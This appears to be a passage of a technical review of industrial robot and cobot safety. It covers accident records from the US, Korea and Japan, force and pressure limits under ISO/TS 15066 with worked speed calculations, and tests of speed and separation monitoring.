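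Some people are injured when a robot restarts while they are adjusting or fixing equipment nearby. On 23 June 2017, an employee entered a cell to adjust the guide rails on which a robot placed drive-shaft parts. The robot cycled and pinned the employee against a conveyor, causing a puncture wound to the chest, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Injured When Pinned By Gantry Robot*. On 18 June 2016, Regina Elsea and three co-workers entered a robotic station to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted and pushed her into another machine, and she died. The trade publication OHS Insider reports that OSHA cited the manufacturer for 23 violations and two staffing agencies for two each, with total penalties of more than $2.5 million. The charges included letting workers enter a robotic cell without shutting down and securing the equipment.

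The table lists the layers of oversight that seem to have failed in the main cases. Most of these judgements are inferences from a few sentences, and a full investigation file could change them.

| Accident | Official record | Task | Barrier | Layer that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 death | Washington State 71-171-2018 | Removing plastic | None, only sensors | Worker skipped the emergency stop; employer had not dealt with a known nuisance |
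| 2016 death | OSHA citations | Clearing a sensor fault | Robotic cell | Employer allowed entry without lockout |
| 2017 injury | OSHA 96781.015 | Adjusting guide rails | Robotic cell | Safety functions did not prevent the cycle; lockout probably missing |
| 2018 death | OSHA 104653.015 | Checking a repaired sensor | Robotic cell | Safety functions did not stop the robot; worker entered during a cycle |
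| 2019 injury | OSHA 113677.015 | Troubleshooting a laser | Interlocked door | Safety functions did not detect a person behind a shut door |
| 2021 injury | OSHA 138450.015 | Working on a vehicle | None mentioned | Safety functions of the second vehicle; probably the employer's plan for repairs |

The public authority appears in these cases only after someone was hurt.

### The Korean series

A few cases picked for their detail cannot show how common each pattern is. The best source for that is a South Korean series in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (2021). Lee, Shin and Lim collected 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019 in which robots injured their operators, using government accident statistics and investigation reports from the Korean safety agency. They sorted each accident by type, task and injured body part, then assigned direct causes (the immediate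 unsafe act or condition) and root causes (the reasons behind it) using a commercial method called the Systematic Cause Analysis Technique.

In 191 cases (52%) the robot trapped or crushed part of the body, for example between its arm and a fixed structure. Another 134 (36%) were collisions. Hands and fingers were injured most often (113 cases), followed by the head and face (90).

The researchers classified the direct cause as unsafe behaviour in 237 accidents. Of these, 148 involved "access to dangerous places or parts", 63 involved excessive actions or movements, and 13 involved somebody else operating the robot. The other 132 accidents came from unsafe conditions such as malfunctions and faulty repairs.

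This split makes workers look more responsible than the evidence can show. "Access to dangerous places" describes where the person was standing but doesn't explain why the robot could move at that moment, and the Washington death could go under either heading. The root causes are even less certain. Lee and colleagues list inadequate physical capability as a root cause in 335 of the 369 cases, too many for the category to help tell accidents apart. They link entry into dangerous places to heavy workloads, haste and tight deadlines. This is plausible, but the paper presents it as the researchers' interpretation and has no comparison with workers under the same pressure who were not hurt.

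The examination of three real risk assessments is more convincing. In two of them, workers loaded and unloaded a robot with no physical barrier, at distances of under 2 metres for camera modules and under 1.5 metres for mould parts. The camera module assessment listed 27 hazards and the mould part assessment listed 10. None of the three covered stress, work organisation or how hard the task was. All three came from large electronics companies, so smaller firms may do better or worse.

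### Repair, adjustment and normal production

People who work on robot safety often say that normal production is the safe part. After an accident in Germany, Patrick Davison, then standards director at the US robot industry's trade association, said, "It's very unlikely for serious injuries to happen during production." The Association for Advancing Automation's *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, which quotes him, says most accidents happen during installation, maintenance and troubleshooting.

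The American census of workplace deaths mostly supports him. Layne found that the descriptions of 24 of 41 deaths (59%) mentioned maintenance. Of those 24, 17 also specified the kind of maintenance, and 12 of the 17 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. The true shares could be higher, since short descriptions often leave out the task.

In the Korean figures, maintenance accounted for 43% of the accidents and installation or preparation for 11%, which leaves 46% during operation. That seems to contradict him, but Lee and colleagues add that the accidents during operation involved "abnormal jobs", typically removing debris without stopping the robot properly, checking whether products are in good order, or dealing with an emergency when the robot suddenly moves. They do not say how many of the 46% happened while everything was running as planned, and the number may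 be small.

The disagreement is largely about what counts as production. In the bottling warehouse, pulling plastic off the forks was a frequent chore, though an engineer would call it clearing a fault. A death in Japan was just as hard to classify. According to the Shizuoka Labour Bureau, an agency worker on a welding line leaned between a transfer robot and a welding jig in June 2025 to check the equipment during operation. The robot trapped the worker, who died in January 2026. A risk assessment that treats such checks as rare exceptions will underestimate how often people are within a robot's reach.

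Like the injury counts, these shares don't measure danger per hour, because employers don't normally record how long people spend near a robot. In Korea, maintenance and installation account for 54% of the accidents. If they took up 5% of the time people spend near robots, an hour of that work would be about 22 times as dangerous as an hour of operation. If they took up half the time, the two would be almost equally dangerous.

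### What fenced accidents can show about fenceless work

Most of the robots in these cases stood in cells or behind doors, but at the moment of injury the barrier no longer separated the person from the running robot. A cobot's user may work in that position for a whole shift, so the problems of restarting also apply to cobots. An arm that stops for a person and resumes when the space seems clear has the same weakness as the forklift if its sensors miss someone crouching beside it. The sharp probe on the 2018 jig would also be a hazard next to any arm, however light.

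The severity of injuries should carry over much less to cobots, because a cobot with working force limits cannot push as hard as a welding robot. A fence keeps people out during production, so most of those hurt inside it are there to fix something. Without a fence, people are also within reach during normal work, so a larger share of injuries should happen then.

Other unfenced machines besides the driverless forklift have injured people. Suresh and colleagues mention a worker in Ohio who reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch when the wheel moved and ran over the worker's hand. Schoonover and colleagues describe two injuries from demolition robots, which an operator steers by remote control. One operator bumped the controller against the machine while moving its power cable, and the machine pinned him to a wall. The other was standing in a tight space when the machine shifted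 and crushed his foot. Neither robot was adapting to anything, so these cases show the danger of standing close to a heavy machine but little about how to oversee adaptive ones.

A 2023 death in South Korea may be closer to the errors people fear from learned policies. The Telegraph's *Man crushed to death by robot that mistook him for a box* (2023) reports that an industrial robot crushed a man after misidentifying him as a box of vegetables. If that is right, the sensing was at fault, whereas the sensors in the bottling warehouse correctly detected that the plastic was gone. However, a newspaper headline is weak evidence of how a robot's software classified an object.

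### No documented cobot injury

A brief search in English, French, Korean and Japanese found no report attributing an investigated injury to a cobot. OSHA's list of accidents under the keyword "robot" has 20 entries from January 2019 to February 2024, and none of the titles mentions a cobot. The titles are short, so one of the accidents could still have involved a cobot.

Some publications imply that such injuries are common. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Industrial robotics and workplace safety* warns that "higher rates of serious injuries are occurring" as more cobots share space with workers, but gives no figure. The Ohio study counted claims from "collaborative" applications, but that category is much broader than cobots, and the study has no injury rates. For *Working safely with collaborative robots*, Amin, Cockburn and colleagues (2022) reviewed the literature and interviewed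 people in the industry for an Australian state government. They list collisions, pinch points, flying debris and loss of control among the physical risks. The list is useful for a risk assessment but doesn't show how often these incidents happen.

Lee and Lim (2024), in *Development of an Enhanced Risk Assessment Model for Human–Robot Collaboration*, tried a checklist for collaborative work at six sites. The four sites with past robot accidents scored worse than the two without. The paper does not present the accidents as cobot accidents. The study used three or four interviews per site, and staff may have become more critical after an accident.

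The missing cases could mean that cobots are safe, or that they cause many bruises and a few cuts that nobody investigates, since investigators concentrate on deaths and severe injuries. Near misses are recorded even less often. Workers at the bottling company must have cleared many strips of plastic without harm, and we would learn more about the risk from knowing how many, and how often they skipped the emergency stop, than from the one death. Investigators also know the outcome when they start, so the fatal step looks more obviously wrong to them than it probably did to someone who had taken it before.

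Even severe accidents can be hard to find or recognise in the records. The 2019 injury behind the interlocked door is missing from OSHA's keyword list, although the list covers that month and the title of the OSHA record includes the words "robotic arm". Fortune reports that Tesla's injury report to the county described a worker with a "laceration, cut or open wound" from a robot. That description leaves out the witnesses' account that one of three robots had been left on.

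## Contact tests and power and force limiting

Most accident reports involve robots that people were not supposed to be near while they were moving. Power and force limiting (PFL) allows a robot arm to touch people, so safety depends on how hard it presses and what it presses with. Researchers test this by driving cobots and weighted pendulums into force gauges, animal tissue and volunteers.

### From torque to a protective stop

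The controller calculates the torque, or turning force, that each joint needs from the arm's planned path, the weight of the arm and the weight of the payload, which the installer enters. Some cobots, such as KUKA's LBR iiwa, measure the actual torque with a sensor in every joint, and others estimate it from the current in their motors. If the actual torque differs from the calculated torque by more than a set threshold, something is probably pushing against the arm, and the controller triggers a protective stop. Some arms also back away. Entering the wrong payload makes the calculated torque wrong, so the arm may stop for no reason or react late when it hits someone.

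Stopping the robot on contact limits the force of a squeeze much better than that of a blow, because a blow reaches its peak so quickly. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes tests in which a pendulum struck volunteers' arms and thighs, and the force peaked on average 28 to 41 milliseconds after contact. A cobot can take several times as long to stop. In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2020), a UR10e, a larger arm from Universal Robots, had a permitted stopping time of 300 milliseconds. In the same study, lowering the collision threshold of an iiwa from 30 to 10 newton metres reduced the peak forces by only about 5% on average. The peak depends mainly on the arm's speed and mass, so PFL also has to cap the speed.

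ISO/TS 15066, whose contact limits are now part of ISO 10218, sets separate limits for transient and quasi-static contact. A transient contact is a blow that lasts less than half a second and from which the person can recoil. In a quasi-static contact, the arm traps part of the body against something and keeps pressing. The force limit for the hand is 280 newtons for a blow and 140 newtons, roughly the weight of a 14-kilogram object, for a squeeze. The limit for a blow is also twice the limit for a squeeze on most other body parts, but not on the skull, forehead or face.

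These definitions do not settle how to classify the contact when an arm comes down on a hand resting on a table and retreats within half a second. The hand cannot recoil, which suggests a squeeze, but the contact is short, which suggests a blow. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) worked through five readings of ISO/TS 15066 for this case. For the same arm and hand, the speed limit was about 1.25 metres per second under one reading and 0.28 under another.

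### The formula and an example

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, ISO/TS 15066 treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The masses stand for the robot and the body part, and the spring stands for the soft tissue. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, set out the derivation step by step. When the robot hits a body part at speed v, the tissue compresses until both masses move at the same speed. By then they have lost kinetic energy equal to ½μv², where μ is the reduced mass:

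μ = (m_R × m_H) ÷ (m_R + m_H)

Here m_R is the mass of the robot and m_H the mass of the body part. For m_R, the standard takes half the mass of the arm's moving parts plus the payload. The lost energy is now in the compressed tissue, which stores F²/2k when it presses back with force F and has stiffness k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F ÷ √(μk)

The speed limit applies to the arm's speed relative to the person, so the arm has to move more slowly if the person leans towards it. The force peaks at the moment of greatest compression, so what happens afterwards does not affect the result.

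Suppose a cobot has 20 kilograms of moving mass and carries a 2-kilogram part, so m_R is 12 kilograms. ISO/TS 15066 gives the chest a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, and the hand 0.6 kilograms and 75 newtons per millimetre. The limit for a blow to either is 280 newtons. For the chest, μ is 9.2 kilograms and the permitted speed is 280 ÷ √(9.2 × 25,000), or 0.58 metres per second. The table also shows the permitted speeds with a 10-kilogram payload and for a trapped hand.

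| Contact | Force limit | Speed with 2 kg payload | Speed with 10 kg payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to recoil | 280 N | 0.58 m/s | 0.48 m/s |
| Hand, free to recoil | 280 N | 1.35 m/s | 1.34 m/s |
| Hand, trapped | 140 N | 0.15 m/s | 0.11 m/s |

The payload hardly matters for a free hand, because the hand is so light that the arm knocks it away. A trapped hand cannot move, so the tissue absorbs all the robot's energy, and μ equals the whole mass of the robot. The last row of the table uses this assumption, which Zanella and colleagues recommend. They note that ISO/TS 15066 halves the force limit for a trapped body part but does not adjust the body part's mass. If the hand's mass stayed at 0.6 kilograms, the formula would allow 0.68 metres per second with the lighter payload, more than four times the speed in the table. Zanella and colleagues conclude that the standard's method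 may underestimate the risk of trapping, especially for the neck, hands and arms.

Most cobots cannot detect which part of the body they are about to hit, so the installer has to plan for the most sensitive part within reach. For a light arm without a tool, Zanella and colleagues calculate a limit of about 0.10 metres per second if it could trap someone's face. The same arm could move more than ten times as fast if it could hit only arms or torsos that were free to recoil. This difference gives installers an incentive to assume that nobody will put their face near the robot.

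### Why a sharp tool defeats a force limit

A force limit alone cannot prevent cuts and punctures, because these depend on pressure, which rises as the contact area shrinks. An arm pressing with 140 newtons exerts 140 newtons per square centimetre through a flat pad of one square centimetre, but 14,000 through a tip of one square millimetre. The standard therefore also limits pressure. Under a pressure limit, the permitted speed is proportional to the contact area, so halving the area halves the permitted speed.

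Even the pressure limits do not cover edges and points, because they are based on tests that used only blunt or slightly rounded surfaces on volunteers. ISO/TS 15066 tells integrators to avoid sharp contact altogether, which is difficult when the robot drives screws or handles sheet metal.

*A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* (Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments by the German Aerospace Center, a government research body. A robot arm struck or stabbed lamb tissue and artificial skin with tools such as a screwdriver, a knife and a needle. Without collision detection, the tools penetrated deeply. With detection and an automatic stop, the forces fell significantly and the researchers saw no injuries. Some tests also involved contact with a human arm under controlled conditions. The summary gives no forces, speeds or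 number of participants, so readers cannot tell from it how much safety margin the stop left. The researchers still ruled out sharp-edged tools for work near people.

Other researchers have tried to find out how fast a sharp object can move before it cuts. In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) dropped weights tipped with a wedge, a pointed corner or a thin metal sheet onto pig claws (351 tests) and chicken drumsticks (117 tests), as substitutes for human fingers that cannot move away. The injuries ranged from marks on the skin to damaged bone. In *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) swung similar shapes against pig's feet that could recoil, in 1,080 impacts at 1 to 2 metres per second. Seven impacts injured a tendon. Impacts at 70 degrees, close to head-on, caused 80 skin cuts, while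 more glancing ones at 45 degrees caused 27, so testing head-on impacts seems to cover the worse case for a hand that is free to move.

Pig skin is an imperfect stand-in for human skin. Slaughterhouses treat it with heat, which makes it tougher, so an impact that leaves a pig's foot intact might still cut a person. The 2024 team added the drumsticks partly because chicken skin is thinner, but chicken bones are hollow and break differently.

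### Where the limits come from

The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers slowly pressed a small probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults, 43% of them women, and recorded the pressure at which it began to hurt. The force limits have a weaker basis. They come from a survey of older literature and were meant to be preliminary, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022). The rule that a blow may be twice as strong as a squeeze also comes from earlier work.

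Behrens and colleagues, most of them at the research institute Fraunhofer IFF or the university hospital in Magdeburg, set out to replace these estimates by testing 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body. For squeezes, a hand-cranked device pushed a probe into the skin at one millimetre per second until the volunteer pressed a switch to signal slight pain. For blows, a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms struck the same spot repeatedly, a little faster each time, until the volunteer said stop. The two probes were a soft disc 30 millimetres across and a 14-millimetre aluminium square with rounded edges. Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they could not tense their muscles before a blow. The doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow there might damage nerves, so the limit for that muscle is an estimate.

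Han and colleagues tested only the upper arm and the thigh, on 37 men in South Korea. They used a 13-kilogram pendulum at speeds starting at 0.8 metres per second and going up to 2. It carried either a cylinder with a radius of 40 millimetres or a wedge with a rounded edge. They left the arm or leg free to move, whereas the Fraunhofer team held it in place with straps and cushions. The table compares the resulting limits for a blow with those in the standard.

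| Body part | ISO/TS 15066 | Han and colleagues, cylinder | Han and colleagues, wedge | Behrens and colleagues, soft disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper arm | 300 N | 272 N | 168 N | 115 N |
| Thigh | 440 N | 311 N | 255 N | 204 N |

All the measured limits are 9% to 62% below the standard's. The gap depends heavily on the shape of the surface and on whether the limb can move, so no single force limit is correct for the thigh. For a blow to the breastbone or the chest muscle, Behrens and colleagues propose 110 newtons, compared with 280 in the standard. In the worked example, that would reduce the permitted speed for the chest from 0.58 to 0.23 metres per second. They propose 250 newtons for a blow to the back of the hand, close to the current 280.

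The Mainz pressure figures also look high. When the Fraunhofer team repeated the test on 11 people with the same kind of probe, the Mainz values were on average almost three times theirs. For the abdomen, Mainz reported a threshold of 335 newtons per square centimetre, which should correspond to a force of about 335 newtons, but it reported a force of 36 newtons. The Fraunhofer group was small, and both teams had to estimate the pressure at the edges of the probe. However, an earlier Korean study of 90 men with the same probe produced figures much closer to Fraunhofer's.

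All these limits also allow more pain than the phrase "pain threshold" suggests. The standard's pressure limits and both newer sets use the 75th percentile, the value at which three quarters of the volunteers felt pain. A contact exactly at such a limit would hurt most people slightly.

### Measured forces and calculated ones

The formula predicts real collisions poorly. Svarny and colleagues drove the UR10e and the iiwa down onto a force gauge with a spring as stiff as a hand, and took 934 measurements. At the same speed, the force varied by more than 100% depending on the arm's position. It was highest low down and close to the robot's base, where many arms pick up parts from a table. For the UR10e and a trapped hand, the formula gave a single speed limit of 0.13 metres per second for the whole workspace. At a point farther out and higher up, the arm could safely move at 0.16 metres per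 second. The UR10e also bounced back on contact, so the higher limit for a blow arguably applied, which would allow 0.36 metres per second. In other places, the formula predicted too little force.

Kirschner and colleagues compared four commercial cobots in 2022 and found that the formula predicted too little force in some tests and too much in others. At the speeds the formula allowed for a trapped hand, the arms should have produced 280 newtons, but one reached 427. For the back, the formula mostly predicted too much force, often by over 100 newtons. The researchers did not test the speeds of about 1.25 metres per second that it allows for a free hand, because they expected the impact on a fixed gauge to exceed its range of 500 newtons.

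One reason for the errors is that the rule counts half the moving mass, but the mass a person feels depends on how the arm is bent and which way it is moving. Another is how the arm reacts when it detects a collision, which manufacturers keep secret. Soft padding also changes the result, and *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) found that the formula matched measurements for padded arms more closely once it included the padding's softness.

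Defenders of the standard can reply that the formula is only a planning aid, and that the 2025 edition obliges integrators who rely on PFL to measure the contact. That is a good reply if integrators measure enough points. Svarny and colleagues showed a way to do this with fewer measurements. They fitted a model to measurements at nine positions and three speeds, and on new positions and speeds it underestimated the force by at most 9%. They suggest adding a 10% margin to the predicted forces, and warn that the model does not transfer to another robot or another direction of movement.

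Kirschner and colleagues estimate that finding a safe speed by measurement takes about 50 minutes for one contact point and one body part, and more than five hours for three points and two body parts. Even a small change to the installation can therefore stop production for most of a working day, which gives a busy workshop a reason to skip the new test.

Integrators also need to know the highest measured force rather than the average. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports that 60 impacts at 0.4 metres per second averaged 98 newtons, with a spread of 44, and calls this safe because the limit is 140. If the spread is a standard deviation and the forces were roughly normally distributed, about one impact in six exceeded the limit.

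### Who took part, and pain as a stand-in for injury

Critics also object that the volunteers do not represent everyone who works near a cobot. This is clearly true of the Korean tests, whose volunteers were all aged 19 to 32 and all men, because too few women applied. It is less true of the Fraunhofer tests, in which 44 of the 112 volunteers were women and each group's average age was around 40. However, the Fraunhofer team excluded people with health conditions that might cause complications, and nobody was older than 67.

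Pain thresholds differ considerably between men and women at some body parts. The statistical model in Behrens and colleagues implies that women's pain threshold for a blunt blow to the upper arm is about 40% lower than men's. The proposed limits assume that 70% of workers are men, so they are too high for a production line staffed mostly by women. Behrens and colleagues reply that a user can enter a different share in the model and get a lower limit. They consider age less important, citing other pain studies, but those studies only address pain. Older skin tears and bruises more easily, and none of the volunteer tests measured how much force causes these injuries.

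None of the three studies included children, and ISO 10218 does not cover places open to the public, although cobots work there. At a chess tournament in Moscow, a Universal Robots arm broke the finger of a seven-year-old opponent. Hamrikova and colleagues report that the supplier said the arm had PFL and should have stopped on contact. They attribute the injury to poor integration, including a rigid gripper, no sensors to detect people and an inadequate risk assessment.

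A more basic objection is that risk assessments have to estimate how badly someone could be hurt, and pain is a poor measure of that because it varies with mood and attention. Some engineers also think pain-based limits make cobots needlessly slow. The usual reply is that pain starts well before injury, so these limits leave a margin. Behrens and colleagues cite studies in which bruising or swelling began at about three times the force at which pain began, and none of their own volunteers was injured. In Han's tests, two impacts reddened the skin and none caused a bruise. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, an earlier Korean study, tested volunteers up to the most pain they could bear, and only a few had minor bruises.

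This reply is fairly convincing for blunt contact, although the margin may be smaller than it sounds. The standard's limits are already 2.2 times the Fraunhofer pain threshold for the thigh and 2.6 times for the upper arm, which would use up most of a threefold margin. The limits are only 1.1 to 1.4 times the threshold in Han's results for the cylinder. The reply does not work for sharp edges, because a thin blade can cut skin with very little force.

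### What a passed test covers

A passed contact test shows that one part of the robot, moving at a given speed and in a given direction, stayed below the limits for one part of the body. Contact within those limits may hurt a healthy adult but is unlikely to cause more than a bruise. The test does not show how often contact will happen, or what happens if the arm hits a body part the assessor did not consider, such as an eye.

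A contact test result holds only while the test conditions stay the same. The payload must match the value set in the controller, because it affects both impact force and collision detection. The gripper and the part it holds must keep the same shape, since a new part with a thin edge can exceed the pressure limit at the same speed. The arm must also keep to the tested area and posture, or the integrator has to measure the worst point the arm can reach. A new test is needed if a software update changes how the arm reacts to a collision, or if padding is worn or missing.

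The permitted speed also depends on what is around the robot. If someone moves a shelf or a vice next to the arm's path, a hand that would have been free can be trapped, which in the worked example reduces the permitted speed from 1.35 to 0.15 metres per second. Comparing checksums would not reveal the move, because the robot's settings stay the same. Only someone who knows what the original test assumed would notice. Workshops do change tools and payloads after installation. A robot that runs a learned policy, or one that can fall over, may also reach people in postures and at speeds that nobody tested.

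## Separation tests and speed and separation monitoring

Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) is meant to slow or stop a robot before it touches someone, whereas force limits matter only once contact occurs. An arm that uses SSM can move faster than power and force limiting (PFL) would allow, and it can carry a blade. But if the sensors miss someone, an arm without force limits may hit them at full speed.

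### From detection to a stop

An SSM system repeats the same steps many times a second. A sensor detects a person, and software estimates the gap between the person and the robot. The software compares this gap with the protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before the person reaches it. If the gap is smaller than that distance, the robot stops.

Many systems also slow the robot before stopping it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in two factory cells. A laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at full speed while both are empty, slows steadily as a person crosses the warning field, reaching half speed when the person is halfway across, and stops when the person enters the protective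 field.

Joe Falco, an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says in Tech Briefs' *How Do Collaborative Robots Spot Human Operators* that the standards leave the choice of sensor mainly to the integrator. Each type of sensor misses something different.

A light curtain is a row of parallel beams that stops a machine when something interrupts one of them. It has to be far enough from the machine for the machine to stop in time. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* gives the usual calculation for this distance, which multiplies the person's approach speed by the total stopping time and adds 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. The added distance allows for a hand slipping between the beams. If d is 30 and the machine takes 0.4 seconds to stop, the curtain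 must be 0.77 metres away for a person walking at 1.6 metres per second. The calculation uses 2 metres per second for fast hand movements, but Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, says designers may use the walking speed once the distance exceeds half a metre.

A light curtain at the entrance to a cell detects people crossing it but not people already inside, much as the interlocked door in the 2019 accident could not detect the worker behind it. People can also reach past the beams. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of the standard for placing such devices, has separate rules for reaching over, through and under a curtain.

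A laser scanner sweeps a beam across a flat plane, usually near the floor. It can follow people as they walk, but it detects their legs and not an arm reaching out above the plane. It also cannot detect a person standing behind a pillar or another person. A simple scanner reacts to a passing cart just as it does to a person.

Depth cameras can locate hands and heads as well as legs, but they need a clear view. Bajrami and colleagues report that depth readings can fail at the edges of objects and on reflective surfaces. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, say that manufacturers have recently begun to sell certified systems that track people in real time. Many camera systems find people with neural networks, whose reliability is harder to prove than that of a light beam.

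### The separation formula

The protective separation distance, S, is the sum of everything that can shrink the gap before the robot has stopped:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other. T_r is the reaction time before the robot starts to brake, and T_s is the time it then takes to stop. B is the braking distance. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach in before the sensor detects it, and Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

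Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm that is moving towards them at 1.0 metres per second. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop, covering 0.15 metres as it brakes. The last column of the table shows the same arm with a slower detector, which adds 0.2 seconds to the reaction time.

| Part of the distance | Fast detector | Slow detector |
|---|---|---|
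| Person walking while the arm reacts and stops | 0.64 m | 0.96 m |
| Arm moving while it reacts | 0.10 m | 0.30 m |
| Arm braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowance for reaching in | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Measurement errors | 0.06 m | 0.06 m |
| Total | 1.15 m | 1.67 m |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the 1.15 metres. Engineers can reduce this part only by making the arm react or stop faster.

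Slowing the arm reduces the required separation but does not eliminate it. At half the speed, the arm with the fast detector still needs 0.75 metres. Even an arm that barely moves needs 0.42 metres, because the person keeps walking while the system reacts and the allowances stay the same. SSM alone therefore does not let anyone work right next to a moving arm. For work that close, integrators have to stop the arm or rely on PFL.

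The formula also shows early whether a floor plan can work. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a paper on governing AI-controlled machines, describes an imaginary station where the arm needs 1.90 metres of separation but the layout leaves at most 1.5. The designers could improve the brakes, move the sensors, put up a barrier or slow the arm. With the paper's figures, slowing the arm from 1.0 to about 0.7 metres per second would be enough.

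The formula does not depend on the arm's planned path, so it works equally well for a learned policy, provided that a separate safety controller caps the speed and triggers the stop. If the stop has to wait for the neural network, the network's computing time becomes part of the reaction time. At the speeds in the table, every extra tenth of a second adds 0.26 metres to the required separation distance.

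### The NIST tests

NIST tested SSM on real equipment while ISO was still drafting the detailed rules. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes a robot arm that hung from an overhead rail. Two laser scanners faced each other about 5 metres apart, roughly 0.4 metres above the floor. Software grouped the scanner readings into legs and the legs into people, then represented each person as a circle with a position and a speed. It represented the robot as four circles and stopped the arm when a person's circle came too close.

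The researchers first had to measure the system's reaction time, which they could not read directly from the robot's controller. They drove the arm past a simple beam sensor that responded in 0.3 milliseconds and recorded where the arm stopped at different speeds. The distance an arm covers while reacting is proportional to its speed, and its braking distance is proportional to the square of its speed, so they could separate the two by fitting a curve. They then repeated the runs with the laser scanners. The arm travelled further before stopping, and they used the extra distance to work out how long the scanners and their software took to detect someone.

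Detecting the person took about 0.25 seconds, more than two thirds of the total delay, and the robot took another 0.11 seconds to react. The researchers had not tried to speed up the data links and said the delays were too long for a real application.

For the main test, the researchers pushed a mannequin on a rolling platform towards the arm while the arm moved back and forth over about 2 metres. Separate infrared cameras measured the positions of both, with an error of at most 5.3 centimetres. In the first trial, the system was set to allow for a person approaching at 2 metres per second, and it ordered a stop at a separation of 2.15 metres. The arm moved at 0.5 metres per second and stopped in time on all four approaches.

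In later trials, the system used the mannequin's measured speed instead of a fixed one. The arm again stopped in time at 0.5 and 1.0 metres per second, but at 2.0 it was still moving when the gap reached 1.15 metres, the safety margin that the researchers had set around the person and the arm. This does not mean that the arm hit the mannequin.

Szabo and colleagues suggest that errors in the mannequin's measured position could explain the overshoot. Another possible cause is that their printed formula for these trials uses a braking distance of 0.025 metres, which is correct for an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second. At the deceleration they measured, an arm moving at 2.0 metres per second needs 0.4 metres. If the software also used 0.025 metres at that speed, it triggered the stop more than a third of a metre too late. The report also gives a general formula in which braking distance grows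 with speed, so the mistake may be only in the printed version. Because braking distance grows with speed, a separation distance that is safe at one speed can be too short at a higher one.

These tests covered one robot and a few approaches by a mannequin that rolled in a straight line without swinging its arms. They show that SSM can work with ordinary scanners, but they provide little evidence of how often it would fail over a year of use. *Performance Metrics of Speed and Separation Monitoring in Shared Workspaces* (Marvel, 2013) proposed scoring such systems on both safety and productivity. When the safety zones around a robot and a person overlap, the metric records the depth of the overlap, so an overlap of a centimetre counts less than one of half a metre.

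Integrators who rely on SSM have less official guidance on testing than those who rely on PFL. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 describes in detail how to measure contact forces. For separation distances, StandICT.eu's *RIA TR R15.1006-202X* lists a US report on test methods as under development. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the new edition does tie SSM more closely to the reliability rules for safety functions and requires integrators to tell users the stopping distances.

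### When an assumption fails

The formula depends on accurate inputs, and engineers have the least control over the person's speed. The usual figure of 1.6 metres per second is a brisk walk. CSA Group's *ISO 13855:2010*, a summary of the previous edition of the placement standard, says the standard does not consider running, jumping or falling. If someone runs at 4 metres per second towards the arm in the worked example, the arm starts to react when the gap is 1.15 metres. The runner arrives about a quarter of a second later, while the arm is still moving at more than half its original speed. The same could happen to a worker who trips towards the robot.

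*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses a speed of 0.8 metres per second for people working around a small UR5 arm, which is lower than the standard walking speed, because the workspace is small. With the paper's other figures, this gives a separation distance of about 0.35 metres, compared with 0.53 at the standard speed. The lower speed may be right for someone seated at a bench, but it would be too low for a colleague who walks up from behind.

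A second assumption is that the sensors can detect everyone. The NIST scanners could not detect a worker approaching while hidden behind another person. Szabo and colleagues wrote software to find areas hidden from the scanners by checking whether at least one scanner had a clear line to each part of the floor. They had not yet connected it to the controller that stopped the robot when they wrote their report. *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes the next step, adding this kind of check to the tracking system.

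The scanners also had a blind spot because their software ignored places where it had recorded a fixed object, such as a conveyor leg. If somebody moved the conveyor, a person could enter where it had stood without triggering a stop, until an operator recorded the background again.

Failing to detect a person matters most when the robot is about to restart. The NIST robot's safety system required someone to press a button after every protective stop. Doing that after each approach would make SSM impractical, so the researchers built a custom interface that let the arm resume by itself once the person was far enough away. The driverless forklift in Washington State also resumed by itself, and it lowered its forks on a man its sensors did not cover.

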